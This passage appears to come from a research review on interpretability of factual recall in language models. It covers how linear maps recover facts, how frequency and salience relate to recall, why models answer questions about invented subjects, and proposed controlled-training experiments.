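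The subject state can also contain information that the model would rarely output unprompted. For example, the state for a person named Mary may encode that she is a woman, although that is not what she is known for. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a concept's vector that their lens can express accounts for only 6% to 7% of its variance. Yet swapping only this part put a new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A readout of what the model is likely to output may therefore capture an influential part of the state but miss most of its contents.

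The results for invented subjects are harder to explain by salience alone. Lu and colleagues asked four models about things that don't exist, such as the constellation of the star "Bolo-03459", where the right response is to say they don't know. Over 15 relations, the models were more likely to make up an answer when the relation was more linear, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Linearity was measured by how much a fitted map improved the direction of the predicted object vector. A star that doesn't exist can't have a salient constellation, so something about the relation as a whole must make an answer easy to produce, perhaps a short list of likely candidates. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate linearity from this possibility.

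### One chain or several causes

Frequency and salience could easily be two stages of the same process. If the training data often mentions Tokyo alongside Japan, the model learns the fact and represents it prominently whenever "Japan" appears in the input, so a linear map can recover it. Among documents that mention a country, the share that also mention its capital is close to a measure of salience in the training data. The size of the answer set would then determine how prominent the answer has to be for the map to recover it.

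The evidence for the first step is good. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, after 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency has a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that OLMo recalls it. Gottesman and colleagues found that co-occurrence predicts recall better than the popularity of the subject or the answer. But frequency doesn't fully determine recall either. Their 1-billion-parameter model forgot some facts that it had seen more than 1,000 times within a stretch of training, and learned others that it had seen at most ten times. It did better on the common facts when the text named both entities instead of using "he" or "the team".

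The link from frequency to salience is less well supported. If the relationships are linear and co-occurrence affects faithfulness only through the lens score, then co-occurrence and the lens score should correlate at about 0.62 (0.46 / 0.74), and controlling for the lens score should remove the correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues have all three quantities for the same relations, but they report the co-occurrence counts as a separate baseline and don't test either prediction.

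The direction of cause and effect is also unresolved. Lu and colleagues found that models answer more accurately on more linear relations, and they speculate that linear structure makes a relation easier to learn from few examples. If so, linearity would partly cause good recall rather than result from it. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, because testing one would require retraining models on altered data.

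### What controlled training could show

Small models trained for the purpose would make such tests practical. Gottesman and colleagues have released 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia, along with about 4,000 checkpoints and a record of which entities appear at each training step. Someone could retrain one of these models with selected sentences removed or repeated and see whether the maps change. Ravfogel and colleagues control their facts completely, but they leave out differences in frequency, which matter most here.

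A useful experiment would train a model on texts about a few thousand invented people and vary three things separately: how many possible answers a relation has, how often each fact appears, and how much other text there is about the same people. Varying the third would separate frequency from salience. For example, adding texts about a musician's hometown would leave the co-occurrence count for the musician's instrument unchanged but reduce the instrument's share of the text about that person. The affine map for instruments should then get worse if salience matters, but work as well as before if only the count matters.

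The same models could be used to test the suggestion that linear relations are easier to learn. One relation would follow a regular pattern that a linear map can capture, another would assign its answers at random, and both would appear equally often in the training text. If the model learned the regular relation from fewer examples, linearity would be helping it learn. The experiments should also include a map fitted to many subjects, since a Jacobian map can fail on a relation that is still linear.
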